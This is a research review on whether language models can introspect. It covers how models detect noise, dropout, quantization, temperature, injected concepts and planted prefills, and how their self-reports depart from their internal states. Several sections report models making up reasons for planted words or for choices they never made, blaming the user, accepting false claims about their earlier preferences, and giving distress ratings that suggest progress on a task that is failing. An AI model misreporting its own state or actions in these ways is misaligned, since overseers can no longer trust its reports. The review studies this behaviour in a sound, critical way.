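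It is unclear how the two Qwen models connect each disturbance with the right word. It is not surprising that the activations contain the information, since a linear probe should easily distinguish dropout from noise. But the models had learned about dropout and noise only from text, and nothing in their documented training had paired either word with the disturbance it names.

Most of the other models could learn the distinction from examples in the prompt. The researchers showed them up to nine pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence had dropout applied and the other had noise, and each sentence was followed by the correct label. Three models then exceeded 75% accuracy on a new sentence, averaged over all perturbation strengths. Llama 3.1 8B stayed around chance. Qwen3-32B did well with one pair of examples even when both perturbations were strong, so it wasn't only separating a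 strong disturbance from a weak one.

Learning from examples is weaker evidence of introspection, because a model can match a new pattern to a labelled one without knowing what the labels mean. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore swapped the labels, calling dropout "noise" and noise "dropout". The models that had done better than chance without examples still learned the swapped labels, but less well than the correct ones. For Qwen3-32B, swapping the labels "X" and "Y" made much less difference. This suggests that the model already had some link between the words and the disturbances, which interfered with learning the wrong labels.

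### A set of models that noticed nothing

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reached the opposite conclusion about detection. He altered one internal component at a time, such as a residual stream site or an attention head, while a model worked on a question from an ordinary benchmark, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. On matched "sham" runs, he asked the same question without altering anything.

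Ferrara measured how often a model gave an altered run a higher detection score than a sham run, counting ties as half. A model with no information would score 0.5, and the eight models together scored 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs. With so many trials, he could show that any real effect must be extremely small. Linear probes on the activations of two of the models identified whether he had intervened, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%.

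Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that Ferrara could score. But its confidence in that answer was lower when he had intervened, and confidence alone distinguished those runs from the others with a score of 0.647. As with Olmo, the yes-or-no answer left out some information about the change.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Ferrara's models had 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, while six of the eight models Fornasiere and colleagues tested had more than 20 billion. Ferrara changed one component, whereas Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer, at strengths chosen because the models could already locate the disturbance. Their positive results therefore show that some models can detect changes to their computation under favourable conditions, not that models usually do.

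### Models that run on fewer bits

Noise and dropout last for one sentence. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, affects everything the model does. The simplest method rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step size s:

w′ = s × round(w / s)

Quantization rounds a model's weights, so with a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the steps are coarser than with 8 bits. Engineers usually give each small group of weights its own step size, and some methods use sample text to choose the rounding that does the least damage. Unlike Gaussian noise, the rounding errors in the weights stay the same every time the model runs.

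Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, asked whether models can tell that this has happened to them. The title refers to a neurological condition in which patients do not recognise their own impairments. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B in their usual 16-bit form and in 8-bit and 4-bit versions, using three quantization methods. Each version answered three questions:

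- Has anyone modified the model internally?
- Does the model use quantized weights?
- Are its weights 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit?

The wording of a question can easily change a model's answer, so the researchers wrote 240 variants of each question by combining 10 introductions, 4 instructions and 6 answer formats, including different orders for the options. For the first two questions, the introduction gave a 50% chance that the change was present. Each model answered every variant three times, giving 720 answers per question for each version.

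None of the models reported its state consistently. The 16-bit models often gave wrong answers too, so Izawa and colleagues compared the versions of each model. They found no meaningful difference between the 16-bit and 8-bit versions. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. Results at 4 bits also varied by almost 20 percentage points between quantization methods, which looks more like erratic answering than recognition.

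The failure at 8 bits is not very surprising, because there was often little damage to notice. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the average score of the 8-bit versions was within 0.2 points of the original for every model except Gemma. Some 4-bit versions scored much worse. Simple rounding to 4 bits cut Qwen3-32B's score of 69.1 by 43.3 points, yet the model's reports at 4 bits, averaged over the quantization methods, changed little.

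In a second condition, the researchers first had the model answer a benchmark question and left that answer in the conversation, so signs of damage could be available in the model's own writing as well as in its activations. Including the answer did not consistently improve the model's reports.

The prompts also told the model to choose a letter and then briefly explain the choice. Izawa and colleagues scored the letters but did not analyse the explanations, which could be useful data because the researchers know each model's true state. If a 16-bit model and its 4-bit version gave the same reason for the same answer, that reason could hardly depend on the precision of their weights.

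### What the text and the activations contain

A model can't report a difference that leaves no trace, so Izawa and colleagues used linear probes to look for traces of quantization. They had the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model answer 3,000 questions. The 16-bit model then read all of the answers, and they used a probe on its activations to predict which version had written each one. Accuracy was just under 40%, compared with 33% by chance. For Gemma, the probe correctly identified 47.6% of the 4-bit answers but did little or no better than chance on the others. These results suggest that a model's own writing contains very few signs of quantization for it to detect.

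The activations of the quantized models were very different. The researchers gave all three versions the same questions and trained a probe on their activations at the last token to tell the versions apart. The probe's accuracy was exactly at chance before the first quantized layer and nearly 100% immediately after it. It fell in the last third of the layers but stayed above 80%.

| What the probe read | Accuracy (chance 33%) |
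|---|---|
| Text written by each version | Just under 40% |
| Activations before the first quantized layer | 33.3% |
| Activations after the first quantized layer | Nearly 100% |
| Only the length of the activation vector | About 60% at best |

A probe that used only the direction of the activation vector did as well as one that used the whole vector, so most of the information lies in the direction. A fixed rule based only on the size of the activations, like the one Singh and colleagues imagined, would miss much of it.

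The probe and the model had different tasks. The researchers trained the probe on 6,300 labelled examples from all three versions. A quantized model has access only to its own version, and no one has told it what the activations of the others look like. Similarly, a person who has worn tinted glasses since birth might be unable to say that they are tinted, even though anyone who could compare several pairs would see the difference.

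The traces also appear to be specific to the quantization method. Izawa and colleagues trained a small add-on to the models that learned to name the bit-width perfectly, but it failed on quantization methods that were not used in training. So a probe can distinguish particular versions of a model even if there is no general signal that the weights are quantized.

### Guessing the temperature

A model's sampling temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. Before turning the scores of the candidate words into probabilities, the program divides them by the temperature T. The ratio between two words is then

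P(a) / P(b) = exp((s(a) − s(b)) / T)

If one word scores 1 point higher than another, it is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 1.9 times as likely at 1.5. A higher temperature therefore gives unusual words a better chance.

Temperature acts only after the last layer has produced its scores, so when a model reads a question about its temperature and begins to answer, its activations don't depend on the setting. The setting can affect later activations only through the words the model has already written.

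Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that a report reached in this way can still be a minimal case of introspection. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. The process need not be direct or hidden from others.

Comșa and Shanahan contrast two examples from Google's Gemini models. When asked to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times. It could not have done so, and they regard its account as an imitation of how human writers describe their work. In the other example, they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote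 that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

The causal chain here is clear, since the temperature affects the style of the sentence and the model judges that style. But the model needed considerable help. When the researchers only asked for its temperature, it usually denied having one and sometimes confused the setting with body temperature. They chose their examples to illustrate a concept and did not measure how often the model was right.

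Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose a researcher takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, and their body temperature caused the reading, but we wouldn't say they had introspected, because anyone who looked at the thermometer could have reported the same thing.

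Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that introspection must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares such access to the way people can recognise their own hunger without watching their behaviour.

Song and colleagues tested four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked each model to write a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judge whether its own temperature was high or low. Every model nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. Three of the four also said "high" more often after writing about imaginary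 creatures than about elephants. The models were judging how unusual the sentence was, which depended more on the request than on the temperature.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues gave the sentences to all four models and asked them to guess the temperature of the model that had written each one. If a model had privileged access, its judgement of its own temperature should have been more accurate than another model's guess. It was no more accurate, and neither kind of judgement was better than chance.

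The comparison has two weaknesses. When performance is at chance throughout, an advantage has little room to appear. The models also judged their own temperature while running at that temperature, which went as high as 2, but guessed about the sentences at temperature 0. The added randomness could have made their self-reports less accurate.

Even so, the result is informative, because a model could in principle estimate its own temperature better than an outsider could. As it processes its own sentence, it computes how likely it would have been to choose each word. If many of the words were unlikely, the temperature was probably high. Another model would compute different probabilities. The models in this experiment showed no sign of using that information.

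### Whether a model needs something to compare with

The experiments differ in how much of the conversation the change affects:

| Change | Where it acts | How long it lasts | What the models reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout or noise | Attention and MLP outputs | One sentence | Most larger models noticed strong changes |
| Quantization | Weights | The whole conversation | No consistent reports |
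| Temperature | Choice of words after the last layer | The whole reply | Guesses based on style, no better than chance |

A possible explanation is that a brief change leaves the model some undisturbed text to compare with. Even when Fornasiere and colleagues showed a model only one sentence, they left the instructions before it and the question after it undisturbed. A constant change, such as quantizing the weights, alters how the model processes every token, so no undisturbed text is left for comparison.

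Attention heads offer a way this could work. A head gives each earlier position j a score s(j) and turns the scores into shares of its attention:

share(j) = exp(s(j)) / (exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(n)))

If an attention head gives ten positions equal scores, each gets 10% of the attention. If a disturbance adds 2 to the score of one position, its share rises to about 45%. If it adds 2 to all ten scores, every share stays at 10%, because the increase cancels out. The head would therefore respond to a local change but not to a uniform one.

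Work on injected concepts is consistent with this. Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten positions, asked the model which one, and found two small groups of attention heads that matter for the task. "Gate" heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports any change, and "router" heads in a later layer help it choose the position. The gate heads also responded more strongly to the concepts that the models located more accurately. But each change was local, so the experiment doesn't show what these heads do when a change affects every position.

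The explanation remains a hypothesis, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. Fornasiere and colleagues chose strengths that the models could notice, whereas 8-bit quantization barely affected most of the models. The studies asked different questions, and only Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B appeared in both. Quantization may also be harder to report because it produces a different kind of error. Fornasiere and colleagues say they would like to test quantization.

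Researchers could separate these possibilities by testing the same model with noise and quantization, each applied either to one sentence or to the whole conversation. To quantize one sentence, they could process its tokens with the 4-bit weights and the rest with the 16-bit weights. They would need to match the size of the disturbance in all four conditions and check that the model could still answer simple questions.

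If the model needs an undisturbed part of the prompt for comparison, it should report both noise and quantization when they affect one sentence and miss both when they affect the whole prompt. If the kind of change matters more, it should report noise and miss quantization in either case. Researchers could also extend the disturbance gradually from one sentence to the whole prompt to see whether detection falls as the undisturbed part shrinks.

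Izawa and colleagues suggest training a model to remember its normal, unquantized state, so that it could report a departure from that state instead of matching its activations to a list of known versions. If this worked for quantization methods not used in training, it would show that a model can report a constant change once it has a reference.

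## Reasons given for planted outputs and for changes that did not happen

In the tests described so far, models had to report whether something had changed and, if so, what. Researchers have also asked models why they wrote a word they didn't choose, why they preferred an answer they had rejected, and how they felt after an event that changed nothing. These open questions give models more room to make things up than yes-or-no questions do.

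### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey again asked Claude models which word they thought about as they read a sentence, but this time he used a prefill to make the reply an unrelated word. After a sentence about a crooked painting, for example, the reply was "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically apologised and called it an accident.

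Lindsey repeated the test while adding the vector for "bread" at the tokens of the sentence about the painting. A model processes the whole conversation before it replies, so researchers can alter how it processes an early line without changing any of the words. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intentional. According to Anthropic, the model explained that it had been thinking of a short story in which the word came after the line about the painting. It then called this explanation odd and backed away from it. In Lindsey's other published example, the model gave a more plausible reason and stood by it.

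To measure the effect, Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and planted words, and injected vectors at a range of layers and at strengths from 1 to 16. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply claimed that the word was intended. Lindsey presents the rates for Opus 4.1 as graphs, without stating percentages, but the pattern is clear:

| Injected vector | Where it acted | How often the model disowned the word |
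|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | Typically |
| The planted word | The sentence before the word | Significantly less often, at some layers |
| An unrelated word | The sentence before the word | More often than with the matching vector |
| The planted word | The question after the word | No similar reduction |

The unrelated vector didn't produce the change, so a disturbance alone doesn't explain it. The injected concept has to match the planted word. Timing matters too, because injecting the vector into the later question didn't work. It should have worked if the vector merely made the model more favourable towards bread.

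The effect was strongest slightly past the model's halfway point and absent at the later layer where Opus 4.1 was best at reporting injected thoughts.

Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones. The smaller effects are weak evidence, because Lindsey reports the largest reduction for each model across all layers and strengths. Suppose that a model really disowns the word 90% of the time in every condition. The difference between two sets of 50 trials then has a standard error of

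√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.06

or 6 percentage points. The largest of several dozen such differences could reach about 10 points by chance.

### An internal record and an invented reason

To judge whether it meant to say "bread", a model could recompute what it would have said about the sentence, or it could use the next-word prediction it made just before the planted word. Its attention heads can still read the activations from that prediction when it answers the later question. Lindsey calls this stored prediction the model's "intention".

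He suggests that some attention heads compare the prediction with the word that actually appeared. An attention head measures how well two vectors match by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Suppose that the first number stands for "art" and the second for "bread". If the model predicted "art", its stored prediction might be (5, 0), while the planted word is (0, 1). The match is

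5 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

so the word looks like an accident. If the injection changes the stored prediction to (5, 4), the match rises to 4 and the word looks intended. Nothing in this calculation reveals that a researcher supplied the 4.

The same result can show both that the model used an internal record and that it invented a reason. The conversation contained the same words with and without the injection, so the change in the model's answer must have come from its activations. But the short story did not cause the word to appear. Lindsey had put the word there, and the vector he injected represented bread, not a story.

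The claim "I meant to say it" is, by Lindsey's criteria, grounded and internal but not accurate. The model's activations favoured the word, but the model had not produced it.

We don't know how often models invent reasons in this test. In the systematic trials, Lindsey stopped each reply after 20 tokens because the first few tokens usually showed whether the model was apologising. He scored only whether the model accepted the word. The evidence for invented reasons comes from the published examples.

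The acceptance itself may also have a less introspective explanation. A LessWrong commenter discussing Lindsey's paper suggested that the injection might make the model less certain that the sentence was unrelated to bread, until it tried to spell out the connection. This would fit with how Opus 4.1 backed away from its short story. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, but a model could copy every word correctly and still treat the sentence as related to bread.

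Researchers could separate these explanations by leaving the injection in the sentence and restoring normal activations at the tokens between the sentence and the planted word, where the model makes its prediction. The model should then disown the word again if it relies on its stored prediction, but still accept the word if the injection has changed how it interprets the sentence.

An altered state can also lead a model to make up reasons involving the user. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) used an internal edit to change what models took their task to be. Some models explained the mismatch by claiming that the user had been confused or had corrected a mistake.

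### Recognising planted text without an injection

Other researchers have planted text in a model's turn without changing its activations directly. For *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they selected questions on which models had consistent preferences, then planted text that took the opposite side. A summary from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these prefills when asked, with no false positives. The researchers also use balanced accuracy, which averages the hit rate and the rate of correct denials. For Opus 4.5 this works out at

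(0.09 + 1) / 2 = 54.5% to (0.35 + 1) / 2 = 67.5%

compared with 50% by chance.

Models often went back to their usual preference without reporting that anyone had planted text, so their behaviour contained information that was missing from their reports. Similarly, the confidence of Ferrara's Qwen model reflected a change that its yes-or-no answers did not show.

The reports also depended heavily on whether models were warned and on the style of the planted text. Warning models about possible prefills led them to detect more, but also to report more prefills that weren't there, as we would expect if the warning lowered their threshold for saying yes. Anthropic's models detected planted reasoning much more often when a different model had reworded it, and detection fell when the planted text imitated the tested model's own responses.

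Judging by style doesn't require privileged access. The prompt for a similar test in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) even encourages this approach. It tells Llama 3.1 70B there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the start of its response and asks it to look for unusual phrasing and abrupt changes in style. Lindsey's comparison avoids this problem because the planted word is the same in every condition.

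### Explaining a choice that was never made

Sometimes the earlier state that a reason is supposed to describe never existed. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. At that point, every run had the same transcript, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When the researchers then asked for the choice, the answers were spread across all ten options, so the models had not been favouring the same option every time either.

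The models could retain a secret choice once one was established, but the instruction to choose hadn't created one. When the researchers wrote a particular choice into the context and labelled it secret, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the answer probability. In a separate test that asked for the value behind the number, two models recovered the established choice in all 160 cases.

After a model had named an option, its later preferences agreed with that option about 99% of the time, and its explanations also supported it. If a model first settles on option 7 when it writes "7", any explanation of why it secretly chose 7 beforehand must be invented, even if it sounds sensible. When the researchers established a reason along with the secret choice, the models could report that reason because there was one to recover.

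### Telling a model it chose the other answer

In choice-blindness experiments, psychologists secretly swap a person's recorded choice for another option and ask the person to justify the option they didn't choose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted this test for fifteen models from eight providers. Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot responses, chose the better one in each pair and explained why. Wu then told the model, for example, "Great, so you preferred Response A" when it had chosen B, and asked what made A stronger. The control condition used the same wording with the correct letter. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each model accepted or corrected the false statement.

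Nine of the models accepted the swap on at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it on 4.1% to 33.0%. People missed 91% of the swaps in Wu's companion experiment, but their test was harder. They could no longer see both responses, whereas each model's original choice and explanation remained in the conversation, so the model only had to compare two letters.

A model that accepted the wrong choice could reverse its earlier judgement of both responses. In the only failure in 100 pilot trials, DeepSeek-V3 first chose response B, saying that it steered the discussion towards practical steps, and called A unhelpful and repetitive. When Wu said it had preferred A, the model praised A for being focused and clear and complained that B introduced a confusing tangent. In the main experiment, models were more likely to accept the wrong choice when their original preference was weak. Wu counted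 a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human preference recorded in the dataset.

To find out what the models were relying on, Wu reran the test with a first answer that was only a letter, without an explanation. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models accepted significantly more false statements, one accepted fewer, and six remained almost perfect. Wu concludes that some models depended on comparing the statement with their earlier explanation, while others could reread the two responses and work out which one they had preferred.

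However, the letter DeepSeek-R1 had written was still there, and half the time the model went along with a person who said it had written the other one. This would be choice blindness only if the model failed to detect the contradiction, and it may instead have detected it without mentioning it.

Wu also tested how easily models switch their choice under pressure. He correctly stated which response a model had chosen, then said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median switching rate was 91.4% among the thirteen models he tested with the correct procedure. He treats this as a separate weakness, because models that reliably corrected a false statement made without pressure still switched under pressure. But a model that switches so easily might also accept some false statements to agree with the user, even when it has detected the error. Asking it afterwards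 which response it had originally chosen would help to show whether it had detected the error.

Changing the letter in the model's own turn would match the human experiment more closely. The planted preferences in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* come close to this. If the model reads the edited conversation again from the start, it has no record of its original choice, so it can only compare the letter with what it would choose now.

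### Relief from a tool that does nothing

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether models would report feeling better after an event that left their situation unchanged. He asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit data that would pass a validation check. The task was impossible because the system rejected every submission, each time for a new reason. With every action, the model had to describe its current state in a few words and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

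In half of the 80 main runs, the models could also use a tool that was described to them as clearing their internal caches and returning them to a neutral state, and recommended for "elevated processing strain". The tool only returned a message saying that the reset was complete. In the other runs, the models had a neutral tool that reported that the system was working normally. This comparison is needed because using any tool gives a model a break from rejections, which could itself lower the next rating.

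Szeider compared the rating given with each use of a tool to the rating given at the next action. After models used the relief tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although no model completed the task. Opus, for instance, went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a rating of 3. However, more than half of the relief tool's uses came from Grok.

| Model | Change after relief tool | Change after neutral tool | Estimated effect of relief wording (95% interval) |
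|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.27 ± 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.42 ± 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.24 ± 1.11 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −0.77 ± 0.77 |

The last column comes from a separate statistical model, so it doesn't exactly equal the difference between the first two. Across the four models, the relief wording lowered ratings by an estimated 0.87 points more than the neutral wording. The evidence for this difference is strong for Opus and borderline for Grok. The difference isn't statistically significant for GPT-5.1, which had little room to improve because its average rating was only 2.08 when it used the tool. Szeider's statement that all four models failed the test is therefore based on the drop after the relief tool rather than the comparison with the neutral one.

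The models also decided when to use each tool. Because the relief tool's description mentioned strain, they had a reason to use it when their ratings were unusually high, and unusually high ratings tend to be followed by lower ones anyway. The neutral tool doesn't fully control for this, since its description didn't mention strain. But a return to normal can't easily explain the result for Opus, whose rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 and stayed below 2.7 for the next five actions. Its average across all the runs with the relief tool was 3.01, so a return to normal would have brought it back to about 3.

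Szeider then varied the tool's description and its message separately. The relief description with a plainer message lowered ratings by 1.29 points on average, about as much as the original tool. The relief message with a plainer description had no effect on GPT-5.1, less effect than the original tool on Opus and Grok, and the same effect as the original on Gemini. The test didn't fully separate the two parts, because the plainer description still offered a "fresh start" and the plainer message still claimed that a reset had taken place.

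Szeider also told the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding and to treat the language about strain as cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell significantly after they used the tool, so in those two models the drop wasn't just obedience to the tool's description. Opus stopped using the tool altogether, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

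In these reports, the models may have written what someone would be expected to say after a reset, without any corresponding change in their internal state. Or the description may have changed how they processed the task, and the ratings may have reflected that change. Szeider compares the second possibility to a placebo, since a patient who takes a sugar pill can truthfully report less pain.

His experiment can't distinguish between them because he knew the state of the task but not the models' internal states. He had access to the models only through their providers' online services. Researchers would need a measure of the internal state that doesn't depend on the model's own words. In both cases, the ratings are poor evidence of how a task is going. An engineer who saw a model's reported distress fall from 5 to 3 might think the model had made progress when every submission had failed.

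### Hints planted in the prompt

In related studies, researchers plant a misleading hint in the prompt, check whether it changes the answer, and then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint's influence. As Szeider notes, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that planted features can bias this reasoning, so the steps a model writes are not always what produced its answer.

These studies change the input rather than changing the internal state directly, so the hint affects the model's activations in the same way as any other text. Anyone who reads the prompt can see the hint, so a model doesn't need privileged access to guess that it influenced the answer. The researchers also know less than they would in a perturbation test, because they have to infer from changes in the answers whether the model used the hint.

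*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which researchers gave models documents containing false answers. They examined 2,763 responses that followed them to see how often the reasoning claimed independent knowledge of the false answer. Llama 4 Maverick was a clear outlier, making such claims in 15.2% of its 363 responses, or about 9% after correction. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska. In another case, it vouched for a video game called "Load".

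These rates cover only false claims of knowledge. They would not include reasoning that used the document's answer without saying where it came from, so they don't show how often models left out the real influence on their answers. A model's answer could also contradict its reasoning, as in one response where a Gemini model concluded that the document was wrong but still gave the document's answer.

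Some stated reasons do seem to have a connection with the choice. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, looked at cases where a model rejected a candidate answer because its profile lacked a fact, such as the name of a film's director. He added the missing fact to the profile and compared the effect with that of an irrelevant sentence of the same length. In his largest run, with six open models, the odds that the choice would change were 3.57 times as high with the missing fact (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). If the irrelevant sentence changed 10% of choices, for example, the missing fact would change

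(3.57 × 0.1 / 0.9) / (1 + 3.57 × 0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 28%

So the missing fact appears to have mattered, which we wouldn't expect if the model had simply made up its reason. However, Rastogi's strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more when he added it to the candidate the model had named than when he added the same sentence to a third candidate the model hadn't mentioned. This result had nothing to do with the content of the reason, so a model's explanation may be a better guide to which alternative it was considering than to why it rejected that alternative.

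## Why reports depart from the internal state

Sometimes a model reports an internal state that doesn't exist, as when it claims to have secretly chosen option 7 but made no such choice earlier in the conversation. In other cases, the activations contain the answer and the model still gets it wrong. Four explanations cover most of these failures, and each predicts something different about a model's internals and the effects of training.

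| Explanation | What researchers should find inside the model | What training the model to report should do |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | A linear probe does no better than chance | Little or nothing |
| No readout | A probe succeeds, but no layer leans towards the correct answer | Improve the reports |
| Suppression | Middle layers lean towards the correct answer and later layers reverse it | Improve the reports, as should removing whatever reverses the answer |
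| Default answer learned from human text | The answer follows the wording of the prompt and hardly depends on the state | Help only if there is a signal to use |

The explanations can also combine. A missing signal, a missing readout or suppression can each keep a state from affecting the answer. The model still has to write something, so it can give a default answer it has learned.

### A yes that fades before the output

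Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of suppression in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. In *Latent Introspection*, they added a concept vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first message and a short scripted reply, then removed it. Traces of the injection remained in the information that the model's attention heads had stored about each token for later tokens to use. In a second message, they asked whether the model detected an injected thought. They supplied the words "The answer is" and recorded the probability that the next word was "yes".

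The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model couldn't find a clue in its own words. The steering had also stopped before the question, so it was no longer being applied when the model answered. Averaged over nine concepts, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so a researcher who read only the model's answers would have seen almost only denials.

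The logit lens gave very different results for the intermediate layers. Injected and ordinary runs began to differ at about layer 48. After an injection, the probability of "yes" rose to nearly 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about which concept the researchers had injected rose and fell in the same way, peaking at layers 61 and 62.

Lederman and Mahowald found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that the odds of "yes" also rose and then fell in two much larger models that denied a real injection. But higher odds don't necessarily mean that a model ever favoured "yes". If the odds of "yes" are normally 1 to 10,000, a hundredfold increase brings them to 1 to 100, and the model still strongly favours "no". The near-certain "yes" in Qwen2.5-Coder is better evidence that later layers reverse an answer.

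Even there, the evidence is indirect. The logit lens assumes that every layer represents information the same way the final layer does, which is only roughly true. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also didn't alter the final layers to see whether the correct answer would come through.

### What an explanation in the prompt changes

The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a language model could use its earlier internal states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. Without an injection it rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

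The document might simply have made Qwen readier to say yes. We can check this with L, the log of the odds of "yes" against "no", treating "yes" and "no" as the only possible answers:

Without the document: L rises from −6.2 to −5.8, a change of 0.4

With the document: L rises from −4.8 to −0.4, a change of 4.4

With the document, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. If the document had only raised L by the same amount on every trial, the injection would still have added 0.4 to L, and the probability would have risen to only about 1.2%. The document must therefore have increased the effect of the injected state on the answer. These figures are rough because they start from probabilities averaged over concepts, but the gap is too large for rounding to explain.

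The document's content affected this model's accuracy. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried documents of similar length: one about gardening, one about the history of human introspection, a poetic text and meaningless Latin filler. When the prompt correctly described the injection, the model's balanced accuracy was 70% with the document about introspection and at most 57% with the others. But the model did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights. It could apparently use a trace of the injection without being able to tell what kind of change had left it.

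Accuracy was higher still when the researchers asked a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". It was 68% with no document and 84% with the Latin filler. One possible reason is that the vaguer question doesn't trigger a learned denial of having internal states. Another is that it is easier to answer, since an injected concept could become prominent without the model detecting that anything had happened to it.

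Larger models responded differently to the same documents. With the correct description of the injection, Qwen2.5-72B had an accuracy of 55% without a document and 79% to 94% with any of them, including the filler. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document about introspection reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because false positives rose to 97%. If x is the probability of "yes" after an injection, then

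(x + 0.03) / 2 = 0.379, so x ≈ 73%

After a text arguing that models can introspect was added to the prompt, Llama became more likely to report an injection when there was none than when there was one. The text biased Llama toward answering "yes", much as a learned default would, whereas it made Qwen's answers depend more on whether there had been an injection. The hit rate alone would not distinguish these effects, because both models often answered "yes" after an injection.

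The usual controls leave some doubt about Qwen too. Injections hardly changed its answers to plain factual questions, and random vectors of the same length raised the probability of "yes" by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. But on questions Qwen often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections changed the probability by up to 25.8 points. So some of the effect may come from the model's uncertainty.

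### How Gemma arrives at "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B produces its answer. They injected concepts at layer 37 of 62, then reset one component at a time to the values it has without an injection. If a component matters for detection, resetting it should make Gemma miss more injections.

Resetting the attention heads in any one layer made little difference. The MLP blocks mattered more. Resetting the one in layer 45 reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. That block was also the only component that produced a significant number of detections when the researchers copied its activations from a run with an injection into a run without one.

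The researchers used transcoders, which split an MLP block's computation into many separate features. They selected the 200 features that pushed the answer most strongly towards "no" and called them gates. Many gates also respond to words in or just before negative replies in ordinary text. They are most active when nothing has been injected, and become less active as an injection grows stronger. Resetting the gates reduced detection by about three quarters. Copying their values from injected runs into ordinary ones made Gemma report an injection on up to 25.1% of trials, although there was none.

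Resetting the 200 features that most favoured "yes" had no meaningful effect. Gemma therefore seems to report an injection because something stops pushing it towards "no", rather than because the injection pushes it towards "yes".

The gates get their input from features in earlier layers that the researchers call evidence carriers. Each of the hundreds of thousands of carriers becomes more active when an injection pushes the activations in its preferred direction. Some respond to a topic, and others to surprised interjections or informal changes of subject. No small group of carriers is essential, but together they reduce the gates' activity. When the researchers reset all the carriers that feed the most important gate, its activity roughly doubled.

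A simplified calculation shows why the model needs both kinds of feature. Let x be the size of an injection along some direction, with a negative value for the opposite direction. One carrier responds to positive values and another to negative ones, and both subtract from a gate whose normal activity is b:

gate = max(0, b − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)) = max(0, b − |x|)

With b = 10, the gate's activity is 10 when x is 0 and falls to 4 when x is either 6 or −6. A single feature that only rises or only falls with x could not produce this peak. The real gates also peak at zero.

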